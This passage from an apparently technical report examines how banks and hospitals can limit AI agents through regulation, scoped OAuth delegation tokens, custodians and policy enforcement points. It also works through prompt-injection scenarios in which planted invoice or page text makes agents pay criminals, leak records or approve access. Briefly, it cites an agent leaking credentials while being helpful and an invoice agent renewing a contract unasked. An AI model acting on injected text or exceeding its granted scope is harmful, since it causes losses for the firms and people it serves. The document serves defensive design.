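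Paying the bank's own suppliers may not count as a "critical or important" function, meaning one whose failure would materially damage the firm's finances, services or compliance. An agent that releases customers' payments would easily meet that test. A European bank might therefore have audit rights over the vendors behind its customer-payment agent but only basic contract terms with the vendors behind its supplier-payment agent, even if both agents run on the same model.

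The EU has also dropped a proposal to make firms monitor every subcontractor behind a critical service. The European Commission removed that article from the draft subcontracting rules in 2025 because it went beyond what DORA authorised. The final rules require that firms get advance notice of important subcontracting changes so they can object. DORA puts the largest vendors under direct oversight by EU authorities. Their first list of these vendors, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

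DORA defines an incident more broadly than the American rule does. Its definition includes events that damage the integrity or confidentiality of data even if every service keeps running, so a successful injection could qualify. But the firm has to report only major incidents, and one false payment of $10,000 is unlikely to count as one.

The AI Act instead attaches duties to listed uses, including judging whether a person is creditworthy and pricing life or health insurance. A firm that uses AI for one of these purposes must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it runs and keep its logs for at least six months. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

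Paying suppliers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the high-risk duties will not apply to the payments agent even after 2027. But a bank that used the same general-purpose agent to score loan applicants could take on the duties of the system's maker, because the Act transfers them to whoever changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. For an agent, a new instruction and one more connector may be enough to make that change.

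### Patient records and HIPAA

Health care in the United States divides responsibility more explicitly. Regulations under HIPAA, a 1996 law, bind hospitals, most doctors and health insurers, as well as "business associates", the companies that handle patient information on their behalf. Suppose a hospital's agent reads patients' messages and arranges appointments using a rented model and an outside scheduling agent. The model provider and the scheduling company both receive patient information, so the hospital needs a written agreement with each before sending them any. If the scheduling company relies on a subcontractor, the scheduling company must make the agreement with it, and the hospital need not.

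Business associates are directly liable to the regulator for failing to protect electronic records and for disclosures that their agreements do not permit. The hospital is also liable for a business associate's violation if that company was acting as its agent in the legal sense, which depends largely on how much control the hospital had over the work. A hospital that dictates each step of the scheduling company's service could therefore increase its own liability.

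The access rule lets only "persons or software programs" that have been granted rights use electronic records. Regulators wrote it in 2003, and its wording fits AI agents quite well. Another rule limits most uses of records to the minimum necessary. An appointments agent needs names, contact details and perhaps the reason for a visit, but not whole medical histories. The limit does not apply when one provider requests records from another to treat a patient, so an agent that serves doctors may properly read much more.

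If planted text in a message made the agent send one patient's record to a stranger, the disclosure would count as a breach under HIPAA unless the hospital could show a low probability that the information was compromised. The hospital would have to notify the patient within 60 days of discovering the breach. These duties apply even if no attacker broke into the hospital's network and no one has determined whether the model or the connector was at fault.

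### General rules or rules written for agents

FINRA's approach is the clearest example of technology-neutral supervision. Rule 3110 requires a firm's supervisory system to be reasonably designed for its business. *GenAI*, a chapter of FINRA's 2026 report, suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, where to put a person in the process, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions. Ruppert adds that his observations on agents neither create new requirements nor relieve firms of existing ones.

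The best argument for this approach is that a duty defined by its result is hard to evade. A broker cannot escape Rule 3110 by claiming that its program is not an agent. General wording can also last for decades, as HIPAA's rule on access shows, while detailed advice can become outdated in months. The FSB's June draft suggested that firms adapt their personnel controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees" (TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026)). CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the final version, published on 15 October, dropped the phrase and instead advised firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

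Treating an agent like a new clerk makes some sense, because it should have its own login, limited permissions and someone responsible for it. But personnel controls also rely on judgment and personal accountability, which an agent lacks. A clerk would find it odd if a supplier's email told her to ignore her manager, and she could lose her job for obeying it. A bank can retrain an agent or switch it off, but it cannot shift any of the blame to the agent.

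GFMA (2026), a trade association of global banks and securities firms, asked the FSB to keep its practices principles-based and to stop supervisors from treating its examples as requirements. It also welcomed the FSB's acknowledgement that failing to adopt AI carries risks. Banks prefer discretion, but the request is reasonable because a fixed approval threshold would suit neither a small credit union nor an international bank.

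Supporters of specific rules can point to gaps in general ones. The four-hour reporting test assumes that a failure interrupts a service. Periodic validation assumes that a system stays the same between checks, but a vendor can replace an agent's model overnight. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told the FSB that its practices were clear but not specific or enforceable enough. A firm advised to set risk-based triggers for human approval could set one very high and still claim to have followed the advice. The FSB could not have made the practices compulsory, because its decisions are not binding under its charter.

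A bank can judge for itself how much an agent should be allowed to pay, and examiners can judge the bank by the results. But requirements that vendors report misused agents, or that agents identify themselves in a common format, work only if many companies adopt them, so they are the best candidates for specific, binding rules.

### Who answers for a false payment

Suppose a criminal emails an invoice to the mailbox in vendor A's system, with text that changes a real supplier's bank details. The payments agent copies the new details into its request to vendor C, whose agent wrongly confirms them. The payments agent then pays $10,000 into the criminal's account.

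The bank answers to its supervisor. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* notes that, in the FSB's June draft, institutions and individuals keep ultimate accountability even where machines do most of the monitoring. It is less clear whether an examiner would take action over a single payment, but a pattern of them, or a lack of any explanation, would be more serious.

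The bank probably still owes the real supplier $10,000, because paying a stranger does not normally discharge a debt. That can change if the supplier's carelessness helped the criminal. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford*, a car dealer sent about $736,000 to a hacker who had got into the selling dealer's email. In 2018 a federal appeals court ordered a trial on which dealer had been better placed to prevent the fraud.

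The bank also cannot easily disown the payment. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets software bind the party using it even if no person reviewed the transaction. Its drafters assumed in 1999 that such programs would follow preset instructions, but noted in their commentary that courts might have to adapt if AI learned to act autonomously. The receiving bank also has a defence, because state law on large business transfers generally lets it rely on the account number if it does not know that the name and number identify different parties.

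Vendor A delivered an email, as the bank pays it to do, and is unlikely to owe the bank anything unless it promised to filter such messages. The model vendor can argue that the weakness is well known and that it warns of it in its documentation. The bank's best claim is against vendor C, which it hired to catch this error, either for breach of contract or for carelessly supplying false information. The fourth company, if there is one, has no contract with the bank.

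Even with a good claim, the bank may recover little, because suppliers often cap their liability at a year's fees. If vendor C charges $1 per check and runs 200 checks on each of 250 working days, its fees come to $50,000 a year. That would cover the single false payment but only a tenth of a loss at the $500,000 daily limit. A court might also assign part of the fault to the bank for giving the session a token that authorized far more than the batch required.

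Michael Hsu, then head of the OCC, argued in 2024 that too much responsibility fell on companies that use AI and too little on those that provide it. ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024) reports that he proposed a model borrowed from cloud computing that divides duties by the level of service the customer buys. Regulators have not adopted it. Under the draft guidance on third parties, a vendor's credible promise to cover losses would lower the assessed risk of using it, so the division of responsibility would still depend on what each bank can negotiate.

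Insurance coverage is uncertain too, because US courts have disagreed about email fraud. In 2016 one appeals court ruled that a fraudulent transfer was not computer fraud, because the email was only incidental to payments that employees had authorised (*Apache v. Great American*). Two years later another ruled that a company was covered after its staff paid out $4.8 million in response to spoofed emails (*Medidata v. Federal Insurance*). A planted instruction that an agent carries out by itself looks more like computer fraud than either case, because no employee makes the payment. An insurer could argue, however, that the bank had authorised its agent to pay.

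The law is least settled when the money belongs to a consumer. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits a customer's losses from unauthorised transfers, but not from transfers by someone she gave access to her account. If her own AI agent obeys a planted instruction and sends her savings to a thief, a court might treat the agent as someone she gave access, or as a tool she used to make the transfer herself, and in either case she would bear the loss. If the court instead held that the thief made the transfer, the bank would bear most of it. The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* says the question of who is responsible in such cases is "not yet fully answered" and asks for the clarity that the 1978 law gave to electronic payments.

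## Scoped credentials

A bank can remove much of the payments agent's excess authority by giving it a scoped credential, a token that covers only the operations, resources, amounts and time a task needs. OAuth supplies most of what is needed to issue one, but it is much harder to keep the limits intact as work passes from the clerk to the payments agent and then to vendor C.

### From consent to revocation

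An agent that works for a person normally gets its token through that person's consent. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft of good practice, describes the sequence. The clerk signs in to the bank's authorization server in her browser, preferably with a passkey or another method that resists phishing, and the server asks her to approve the access the agent requests. If she agrees, the server sends a short code through her browser to the agent's host. The host must prove its own identity to exchange the code for a token. A reconciliation agent on standing orders has no clerk to ask, so its host requests a token in the agent's own name.

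The token that comes back has a scope, an expiry time and an audience, the service that may accept it. If a thief steals a token whose audience is vendor B's document store, the payment system will refuse it. The bank can also tie a token to a cryptographic key, so the service accepts a request only if the sender proves it has the key. A thief who finds such a token in a log file cannot use it. Key binding would have helped in the Klue theft only if the attackers' code could not also reach the keys.

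Kasselman's group recommends that an agent's credentials expire soon after issue, which limits how long a thief can use them. They advise against static API keys, which are long-lived passwords for software, because these keys do not prove who is using them and are awkward to replace.

The bank can also revoke a token before it expires. Some services check every token with the authorization server, so they reject a revoked token immediately. Others only check the server's signature on the token, which is faster, but they keep accepting a revoked token until it expires or they fetch an updated revocation list.

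### Naming both the clerk and the agent

After the clerk consents, the host may hold a token for everything she approved, which is more than any one service should receive. Token exchange, the procedure in RFC 8693, lets the host trade that token for a narrower one:

1. The host sends the authorization server the clerk's token (the subject token) and the agent's own (the actor token), and names the service and scope it wants.
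2. The server checks that both tokens are valid, that the clerk has the authority in question and that the agent may act for her.
3. The server issues a new token for that one service.
4. The host attaches the new token to its request, and the payment system checks the signature, audience, expiry and scope before it queues anything.

With invented names, and with a clock time in place of the count of seconds that real tokens use, the new token might look like this:

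```
{
  "iss": "bank-login",
  "aud": "payment-system",
  "sub": "accounts-clerk-12",
  "act": { "sub": "payments-agent" },
  "scope": "payments:queue",
  "exp": "10:00"
}
```

The first two fields are the issuer and the audience. The *sub* (subject) field names the clerk, whose authority the agent is using, and the *act* (actor) field names the agent. The payment system can therefore apply both the clerk's $5,000 limit and any limits the bank has set for the agent. If the server left out *act*, the token would identify only the clerk, and the delegation would become an impersonation.

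Engineers do not yet agree on where the agent's name belongs. The good-practice draft puts it in a different field, *client_id*, which identifies the registered software that requested the token. McGuinness points out that several agents or plug-ins can share one registration, so *client_id* may not show which of them acted. He would always use *act*, and would also include the authority that assigned the agent's name, because two companies may each have an agent called "payments-agent".

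### What MCP requires of tokens

MCP applies OAuth to connectors. According to WorkOS (2026), the agent or its host requests tokens, a separate authorization server issues them, and the MCP server accepts them. The current specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), requires the host's client to name the MCP server it wants to reach whenever it requests a token, and requires that server to check that the token was issued for it.

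The specification also forbids token passthrough, in which an MCP server forwards the token it received to another service. Suppose vendor B keeps its files with a storage company and forwards the bank's token to it. The storage company cannot tell whether the bank or vendor B is calling, and a thief inside the storage company could use the token to read the bank's contracts through vendor B. Vendor B's server should obtain a separate token for the storage company, for instance through token exchange.

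The July 2026 revision tightened registration, the step in which a client identifies itself to an authorization server. According to the list of changes in Model Context Protocol (2026), a client may now use its credentials only with the server that issued them, so the bank's client must register again if vendor B changes authorization servers. The revision also discourages automatic registration on first contact. Instead, the client publishes a description of itself at a fixed address, where authorization servers can look it up.

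All of this applies only where a vendor has chosen to use it, because authorization is still optional in MCP. The previous version, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), covered servers that clients reach over the web, and servers running on the user's own machine were not supposed to follow it. Clients have had to name the target server since June 2025, but WorkOS reports that many implementations still don't. Even a client that complies gets a restricted token only if the authorization server supports the feature. In a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic, none of about 2,000 MCP servers had authentication. That scan is old, but it is a good reason for a bank to test its vendors by sending each server a valid token meant for a different service and checking whether the server refuses it.

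### A record of the chain that does not limit it

Tabata (2026) observes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that MCP's rules cover one connection at a time, whereas authorization in a real deployment may span several services and organisations. RFC 8693 represents longer delegation chains by nesting *act* fields. If the payments agent hands work to vendor C's agent, the new token's *act* field names vendor C's agent, and a second *act* inside it names the payments agent. Each further hand-over adds a layer.

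Under RFC 8693, a service that receives the token considers only its main fields and the current actor. The names of earlier actors are a record and do not limit what the token permits. Suppose the clerk's authority stops at $5,000 and an authorization server further along mistakenly issues a token for $10,000. Every name in the chain would be correct, and the payment system would have a valid token for $10,000. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the service sees the final scope but cannot check whether earlier steps narrowed or widened the authority.

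A token's delegation history can also be false. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) describes a weakness disclosed to the OAuth working group in February 2026. A compromised intermediary can present a subject token from one delegation with an actor token from another. The authorization server then signs a token for a delegation that never took place.

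### The 2026 proposals

Sweeney estimates that engineers have responded with several dozen Internet-Drafts on agent identity and delegation. An Internet-Draft is a proposal submitted to the IETF that lapses after six months unless its authors renew it. Most of those on agents are individual drafts, which have no official standing. In June the OAuth working group formally took on the subject of agents that act for users.

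Liu and colleagues propose adding a *delegation_chain* field beside *act*, with one record per hand-over. Each record lists the delegator, the recipient, the time and, optionally, the scope or a fuller policy. The authorization server must sign every record, and the delegating agent should also sign so that a compromised server cannot invent a delegation alone. Each hand-over may only keep or narrow the scope, and the server can pause a delegation until the user consents. The draft handles only linear chains, so it does not yet suit an agent that splits a task among helpers and merges their results.

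In *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, Asor (2026) proposes tokens that let the receiving service check the whole chain without contacting an authorization server. Each token lists permitted actions, targets and limits such as a maximum amount. It also contains a hash of its parent, a short fingerprint of the parent's exact bytes, so nobody can attach the child to a parent with broader authority. If *P* is the parent's authority and *R* is what the next agent requests, the child's authority is the overlap, *C* = *P* ∧ *R*, which can never exceed *P*, even if an injected agent asks for more. With a parent limit of $5,000, a request for $2,000 yields $2,000 and a request for $10,000 yields $5,000.

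A child credential that drops one of its parent's limits makes the chain invalid, because a missing limit would otherwise be treated as no limit. If a credential contains a type of limit that the service does not recognise, the service must refuse the action.

Asor's rules cap each token but not the total. The payments agent could derive 20 child tokens worth $5,000 each, or $100,000 in all, from one $5,000 parent token, and his draft leaves the issuer to limit the number of children. Zhou and Zhang describe a smaller case of the same fault, in which a user wants one item but two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one, buy two between them. A limit on the total has to be kept in one place, such as the payment system, which can reserve part of the sum before each payment.

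The good-practice draft by Kasselman and colleagues combines existing standards rather than inventing a new token. It gives every agent a single identifier but leaves open how an instruction like "pay the matching invoices" becomes a list of permissions. It has the most institutional support of the proposals here. Kasselman and colleagues work at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, and WIMSE, the IETF's working group on identity for software, has adopted the draft.

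| Proposal | Status | Expiry of the version described |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation chain (June 2026) | Individual draft, first version | 8 December 2026 |
| Offline-verifiable attenuation (August 2026) | Individual draft, first version | 28 February 2027 |
| Agent authentication (July 2026) | Adopted by WIMSE; draft-ietf-wimse-aims has replaced it | 7 January 2027, had it not been replaced |
| Credential delegation with a custodian (July 2026) | Individual draft, first version | 29 January 2027 |
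| Actor profile (March 2026) | Individual draft | 2 October 2026 |

A bank buying software this year cannot require any of these as a finished standard, but it can ask for tokens with the features they all share: a single audience, a short lifetime, and separate identifiers for the person and the agent.

### Identity assertions between companies

Vendor C's authorization server does not recognise the bank's clerk or its agent. The bank can identify them with an identity assertion, which is a signed statement from one company's identity provider, addressed to another company's authorization server, about who is making a request and for whom.

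McGuinness illustrates the process with an employee whose agent books a trip through an outside travel service. At the bank, the process would begin when the clerk signs in and the host receives proof of her sign-in. The host exchanges this proof at the bank's identity provider for an assertion that names the clerk, the payments agent and vendor C's authorization server. It presents the assertion to that server, which checks it and issues a token under its own rules. Vendor C can then swap this token for a transaction token when it calls its internal services. A transaction token covers one transaction with fixed details, so an attacker who found one could not reuse it for a larger amount.

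The method works only if vendor C already trusts the bank's identity provider, and McGuinness leaves the two companies to establish that trust. It therefore suits a company that connects many online services to one identity provider. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, an extension for this case, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, is now stable. If vendor A adopted it, the mail system's records could name the clerk who started each session, not just the bank.

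The IETF has also approved for publication a general standard for carrying identity between domains. Sweeney notes that it preserves the identities at each step but does not limit what each party may do, so it has the same gap as nested *act* fields. The standard also reveals more about staff, so the bank might prefer to send vendor C a staff number that means nothing outside the bank.

### Tokens that the holder can narrow

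In ordinary OAuth, only the authorization server can narrow a token. An agent that starts a helper for thirty seconds of work must either request a narrower token from the server or give the helper its full token. Attenuating tokens let the holder add limits without contacting the server.

Macaroons, from 2014, are the best-known kind. They use an HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a text to produce a code that nobody can work backwards from. The issuer has a secret key *K* and computes a first code from the token's identifier. Each added limit produces a new code, with the previous code serving as the key:

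- *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)
- *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "read only")
- *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "expires 09:05")

The holder passes on the list of limits and only the last code, *s*₂. The recipient can add another limit but cannot remove one, because that would require *s*₁ or *s*₀. The service repeats the calculation from *K* and compares the results. However, every service that checks a macaroon must hold *K*, and anyone with *K* can also make macaroons. That is tolerable within one company, but the bank would not want vendor C able to create the bank's tokens.

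Biscuit, a newer format, replaces the shared key with public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without being able to make one. Each hand-over adds a signed block whose limits are written in Datalog, a simple logic language.

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) presents the Agent Identity Protocol, which extends Biscuit tokens with agent identities and rules for carrying the tokens over MCP, A2A and ordinary web requests. In one example, the token's first block allows every tool and a $5 budget, the next allows only searching and browsing with a 50-cent budget, and the last allows only searching with a 10-cent budget. Each delegation must include a stated purpose, and the first block limits how many delegations may follow.

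These tokens add so little delay that speed is no reason to avoid them. He measured their overhead on a single computer. A token for one hand-over takes 356 bytes, and checking it takes 0.049 milliseconds in Rust and 0.189 in Python. In the longer form, each further hand-over adds 340 to 380 bytes, and checking a chain of five still takes less than a millisecond. Over real MCP connections on the same machine, the one-step form added 0.22 milliseconds per call, which would add up to less than a fifth of a second over the payments agent's 800 daily calls. In ten runs with two agents using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol accounted for 0.086% of the total time.

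The security test included 600 attack attempts, 100 each of six kinds: using a tool outside the delegated scope, handing work on too many times, replaying an expired token, signing with the wrong key, leaving out the stated purpose, and altering the token. The protocol rejected all 600. A system without signatures rejected none, and one with ordinary signed tokens rejected 400 but accepted those that handed work on too many times or left out the purpose.

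These results are less impressive than they sound. The checks are fixed rules, so repeating an attack 100 times adds little, and the two kinds of attack that only this protocol caught break rules that ordinary tokens do not have. The test shows that the code enforces its rules, but it did not include any attempt to inject text into a model. Prakash acknowledges that the protocol does not stop misuse within the granted scope or the reuse of a stolen token before it expires. The budgets also apply to each token separately, so the system running the agents must track total spending.

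### Keeping credentials away from the model

A model that holds a token can leak it. An attacker might use planted text to extract it, or the model might send it somewhere while trying to be helpful, as the coding assistant did in the NordLayer case. Kasselman and colleagues therefore state that the model must never have access to the agent's credentials or those of its tools. The bank's host meets this requirement because it attaches the token after the model has proposed a request.

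A custodian keeps the credentials away from the host as well. In Sweeney's design, a vault on a separate delegation server holds the user's real tokens. The agent receives a substitute that lists the permitted operations and contains only a reference to the real token. To act, the agent sends the server this substitute and proof that it holds its own key. The server checks the request, uses the real token to call the service, and returns only the result. Long-lived tokens never leave the vault, and the user can revoke all delegated access in one place. The service does not need to support delegation.

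Zhou and Zhang describe similar research systems. In MiniScope, an intermediary makes the agent's requests during a session without revealing reusable credentials. In SUDP, the user approves a precise description of an operation, and the custodian carries out only the matching operation.

Custody prevents theft of credentials better than it prevents their misuse. A payments agent compromised by prompt injection could not steal the payment token, but it could request a false payment, which the custodian would queue if the request fell within the rules. Bu (2026) rightly concludes on the working group's mailing list that the component using the credentials should enforce its own narrower policy, so that it still limits a planner misdirected by injected text.

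A vault also concentrates risk, because a custodian that served hundreds of companies would be as attractive a target as Drift or Klue. A bank that runs its own custodian avoids that exposure but must protect one more critical system. The bank should also check how the called service records the agent's actions, because if the custodian uses the clerk's stored token, those actions may look like hers.

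### A token for vendor C's agent

So far the bank has sent vendor C the supplier's details in the text of each task. It could instead let vendor C's agent read the supplier's record in the bank's register. The details would then come from that record rather than from an email the payments agent had copied, so vendor C might notice if an invoice gave a different account.

Suppose the payments agent holds a token for the register that covers the 20 suppliers in the session and lasts until 10:00. At 09:00 it derives a token for vendor C's agent by the overlap rule:

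| Limit | Payments agent's token | Request for vendor C | Resulting token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 20 suppliers in the batch | Supplier 417 | Supplier 417 |
| Operations | Read, add a note | Read | Read |
| Expiry | 10:00 | 09:05 | 09:05 |
| Further hand-overs | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The *sub* field still names the clerk. The outer *act* field names vendor C's agent, and the inner *act* field names the payments agent. If planted text made the payments agent request every record in the register for vendor C, the result would still cover only the 20 suppliers. If vendor C's agent tried to extend its token to 11:00, the register would reject it.

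Now suppose that an attacker has injected vendor C's agent. It can't read another supplier's record with this token, change the record or pay anyone. It can still do the following:

- It can send supplier 417's bank details to anyone it can reach, because the token governs the reading and not what happens to the data afterwards.
- It can report that a false supplier is genuine, and the payments agent may then pay.
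- It can put instructions for the payments agent, which has wider authority, into its report.
- It can pause the A2A task and ask for another credential.
- It can use vendor C's own access to company registers and other customers' data, over which the bank's token has no control.
- It can repeat the trick with every token it receives, which might expose up to 200 supplier records a day.

The token greatly reduces the largest possible theft, but the false report is as dangerous as before. Vendor C's job is to give an opinion that the bank will act on, and no token can limit that. The payment system has to guard against a false opinion, for example by refusing any account not already in the bank's register.

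### Where limits get lost

A scope is often too coarse to express exactly what the bank has approved. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The system turns this into a credential that permits sending mail, so the mail service correctly accepts a message to Bob. If *P* is the set of actions the bank has approved and *E* is the set its credentials and checks allow, the bank needs *E* ⊆ *P*. A token for queuing payments up to $10,000 fails this test because it also allows payments to suppliers that nobody has approved. Asor's structured limits would help only if the payment system could interpret them.

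Ibrahim and Li add that an agent can come up with actions nobody listed in advance, and that a token's contents stay fixed after issue. If the bank removed a supplier from its approved list at 09:02, a token issued at 09:00 would still name that supplier. They propose that the service check the delegation and its conditions at each request, which is safer but requires the service to have access to current records.

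In several of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, a model chooses the scope by matching the task's wording to the available permissions. Cryptography then prevents anyone from widening the scope later, but it doesn't correct a bad initial choice. The choice is riskier if the model has already read outside content, because an attacker's text could influence it. An agent may also pick a needlessly intrusive plan, and then even the narrowest scope that allows the plan is too wide.

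A payments run is regular enough to avoid most of this, because an ordinary program can work out the batch total and the suppliers before the model reads any message. Contracts are harder because the agent may not know which one it needs until it reads the invoice. Zhou and Zhang suggest granting limited access for exploration first and requiring a separate request for any further access. Under this approach, the agent would read an index of contracts before it could open one.

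Revocation is slow compared with software, especially where services check tokens offline. Asor proposes that tokens at the end of a chain expire within seconds or minutes. The broader parent token, however, stays valid after a narrower one is derived from it. Even minutes are a long time for payments, because an injected agent making one payment a second could reach the bank's $500,000 daily limit in 50 seconds. Short expiry therefore protects data and tokens better than it protects money, so the bank also needs limits on payment amounts. Revocation also doesn't stop a request that a service has already accepted. If the connection fails before the response arrives, the bank must ask the service whether the payment went through.

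Vendor support is uneven, and the bank's tokens can be no more precise than the least capable service allows. If vendor B's store supports only permission to read files, the bank cannot limit a session to 20 contracts without adding an intermediary. McGuinness notes that existing standards give a service no way to advertise support for *act*, so two companies have to agree on this privately. That is impractical for an agent that finds new services as it works.

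Injected text can also lead an agent to consent to access that its user did not ask for. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) reports that text on a page led browser agents to grant such access in all 73 undefended runs. When the receiving service checked attempts against the user's task, it rejected all 70.

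## Checks on each action and on the flow of data

An agent with a valid, narrow and short-lived credential can still do something the bank never wanted, because individually acceptable requests can add up to an unacceptable result. If planted text takes over the payments agent, the agent's token authorizes all 50 of the $10,000 payments it would take to reach the bank's daily ceiling.

A budget for each session would stop the agent sooner. If the bank allows $50,000 per session, which leaves room above the usual $40,000 batch, the payment system accepts five such payments and refuses the sixth. Amazon already sells a check of this kind. According to HKU SPACE's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, which reproduces the company's description, the service compares each payment with the session's cap before signing it, and restores the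 amount to the budget if the signing fails. Checking before signing is important. Spending limits on Amazon's ordinary cloud accounts act only when the budget figures refresh, and InfoQ (2026) reports a practitioner's warning that a thief with a stolen key could run up charges for hours in the meantime.

But the bank runs ten sessions a day, and a criminal can email the mailbox repeatedly. Ten compromised sessions with $50,000 each could still pay out $500,000, so the sessions need to share a budget. The design in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) attaches the budget to the owner's credential and everything derived from it, so an agent that starts a helper gets no additional budget. Several clerks at the bank may start sessions, and a budget per clerk would multiply the amount available just as child tokens do, so the payment system should again enforce the total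 limit.

It can also set a lower daily limit on the total of riskier payments, for example $20,000 across all accounts the bank has never paid before. Legitimate payments to known suppliers could then continue up to the overall daily ceiling, but an attacker using new accounts could receive at most two $10,000 payments a day, however many sessions follow the planted text.

Even a shared budget limits only how much an agent does, and an attacker may still choose which actions use it up. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves this for an agent that may send one message per run. The agent's task is to send Alice's calendar to someone who has asked for a meeting. Planted text in that person's email makes the agent use its one message to send them a password reset code instead. If the agent sends the calendar before it reads the email, it has no message left when it reaches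 the planted text, so every injected message fails. A payments agent can't use this order, because it has to read an invoice before paying it.

Approving each payment in advance doesn't prevent misdirected payments either. In a scenario from *ActWithin* (2026), a finance agent must make four payouts of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves the original recipients, one alternative for each payout, and a rule that at most one recipient may change. Suppose the business then decides to send the 12-unit payout to its alternative recipient and leave the rest unchanged. A compromised agent could instead send the 12 units to the original recipient and the other three payouts to the alternatives. All 24 units would go to the wrong recipients, even though the payer had approved each payment individually. If the payment service also enforced the rule of one change across the whole batch, the agent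 could misdirect at most 16 units.

### Policy enforcement points

The software that applies such rules is a policy enforcement point. It sits outside the model and uses fixed rules to allow, refuse or hold each action after the model proposes it and before it takes effect. It doesn't have to recognise an attack. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and the text of one invitation asks for salary information to be sent to an outside address. The enforcement point refuses because the session has permission only to read the calendar, and it would refuse an innocent request for the same data for the same reason.

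If the bank instead writes "never pay more than the contract price" into the agent's prompt, the model reads the rule alongside the supplier's email and may or may not follow it. Surapani and colleagues add that nobody can verify a model's compliance against every hostile input, and that a prompt leaves no record of a decision. They still want models trained to respect instructions, since a model that does so sends fewer bad requests to the check.

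A second model that reviews the first one's actions has the same weakness, because it also reads text and may misjudge it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, recommends review models for spotting ambiguous cases but warns against relying on them alone to prevent effects that must never happen automatically. OpenAI sells the models, so this advice runs against its commercial interest.

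Surapani and colleagues compare six places for an enforcement point. The table applies their comparison to the bank.

| Where the check runs | What it can use | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | The proposed tool and its inputs | Calls that take another route, such as a helper's |
| In the bank's host | The goal, the batch and everything the agent has read | Anything that runs outside this host |
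| In a wrapper around one tool | The account and the amount | Earlier steps, and side effects inside the tool |
| At an MCP server or gateway | The token and the record requested | Whether an outsider's text prompted the call |
| Around the whole program (a sandbox) | Files, network connections and running programs | Whether a permitted call suits the task |
| In the payment system | The account, the amount and running totals | Who stands behind the credential |

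The bank needs at least one check near the model, where more context about the task is available, and at least one near the point of payment, where checks are harder to get around. The host can confirm that an invoice belongs to the morning's batch, and the payment system can refuse a payment that never went through the host.

When a payment goes through another company, that company also needs to know the limit. Fortune (2026) describes a proposal in which a retailer checks each purchase against a signed record of what the customer authorised, and any agent that takes over part of the task keeps the same reference and stays within the original limit.

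Limits on amount and payee also miss actions that change the nature of the task. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to continue its work. No attacker is involved, and the vendor and price are acceptable, but renewing means entering into a contract. A rule that the agent may pay only invoices already in the batch would prevent the renewal.

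### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A company can also check an agent for dangerous combinations of properties before it runs. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three properties that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent that can load an image from a web address, or show the user a link to click, has the third property because it can put stolen data in the address. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", notes that vendors cannot fix a combination that the customer assembles. A mail connector from vendor A and a document connector from vendor B may each be secure, but an agent that uses both can have all three properties.

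Meta turned the idea into a design rule. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of the following properties in one session, until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

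An agent that needs all three properties should not act without supervision by a person or some other reliable check. Property C also covers deletions and payments, so the rule applies to harms other than data theft.

Under this rule, a payments agent may not read suppliers' emails unsupervised, even though its job is to read them and pay the suppliers. The payment tool is a sensitive system that changes state, so it has both B and C by itself. The same applies to a customer-service agent that issues refunds. In Meta's own examples, a travel assistant reads the web and holds the user's details, so it must ask before it books anything, and a coding agent with access to production systems may read only material that passes a filter on who wrote it. Meta accepts that the rule fits badly where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective, as in a process that runs in the background.

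The bank can satisfy the rule by splitting the work. One agent reads the emails, has no payment tool, and fills in a form with a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount. A second agent, or an ordinary program, reads only the form and pays. An outsider can still influence the form, but a program can compare a false amount in a numeric field with the contract, whereas free text could carry an instruction. Meta also allows an agent to change its properties during a session, for example by searching the web first and then losing its outside connections before it opens internal systems.

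The rule counts an agent's properties without regard to amounts, so an agent that can pay $10 scores the same as one that can pay $10 million. Meta says the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, excessive permissions or false information in an answer.

### Session-scoped authorization in *Bounded Agents*

The Rule of Two bans a combination for a whole session, but an enforcement point that remembers what the agent has done can wait and refuse only the step that would complete it. The session checks that Muruaga tested work this way. At the start of a session, software outside the model creates and signs a record that the agent cannot alter. It contains:

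- a scope *S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*), where *R* is the permitted resources, *A* the permitted types of action, *D* the permitted classes of data, and *X* the pairs of action types that may not both occur;
- the chain of principals, with ceilings on matters such as the number of hand-overs, irreversible effects and cost;
- the types of action the agent has already carried out, in order;
- a declared purpose, which the person starting the session sets in advance.

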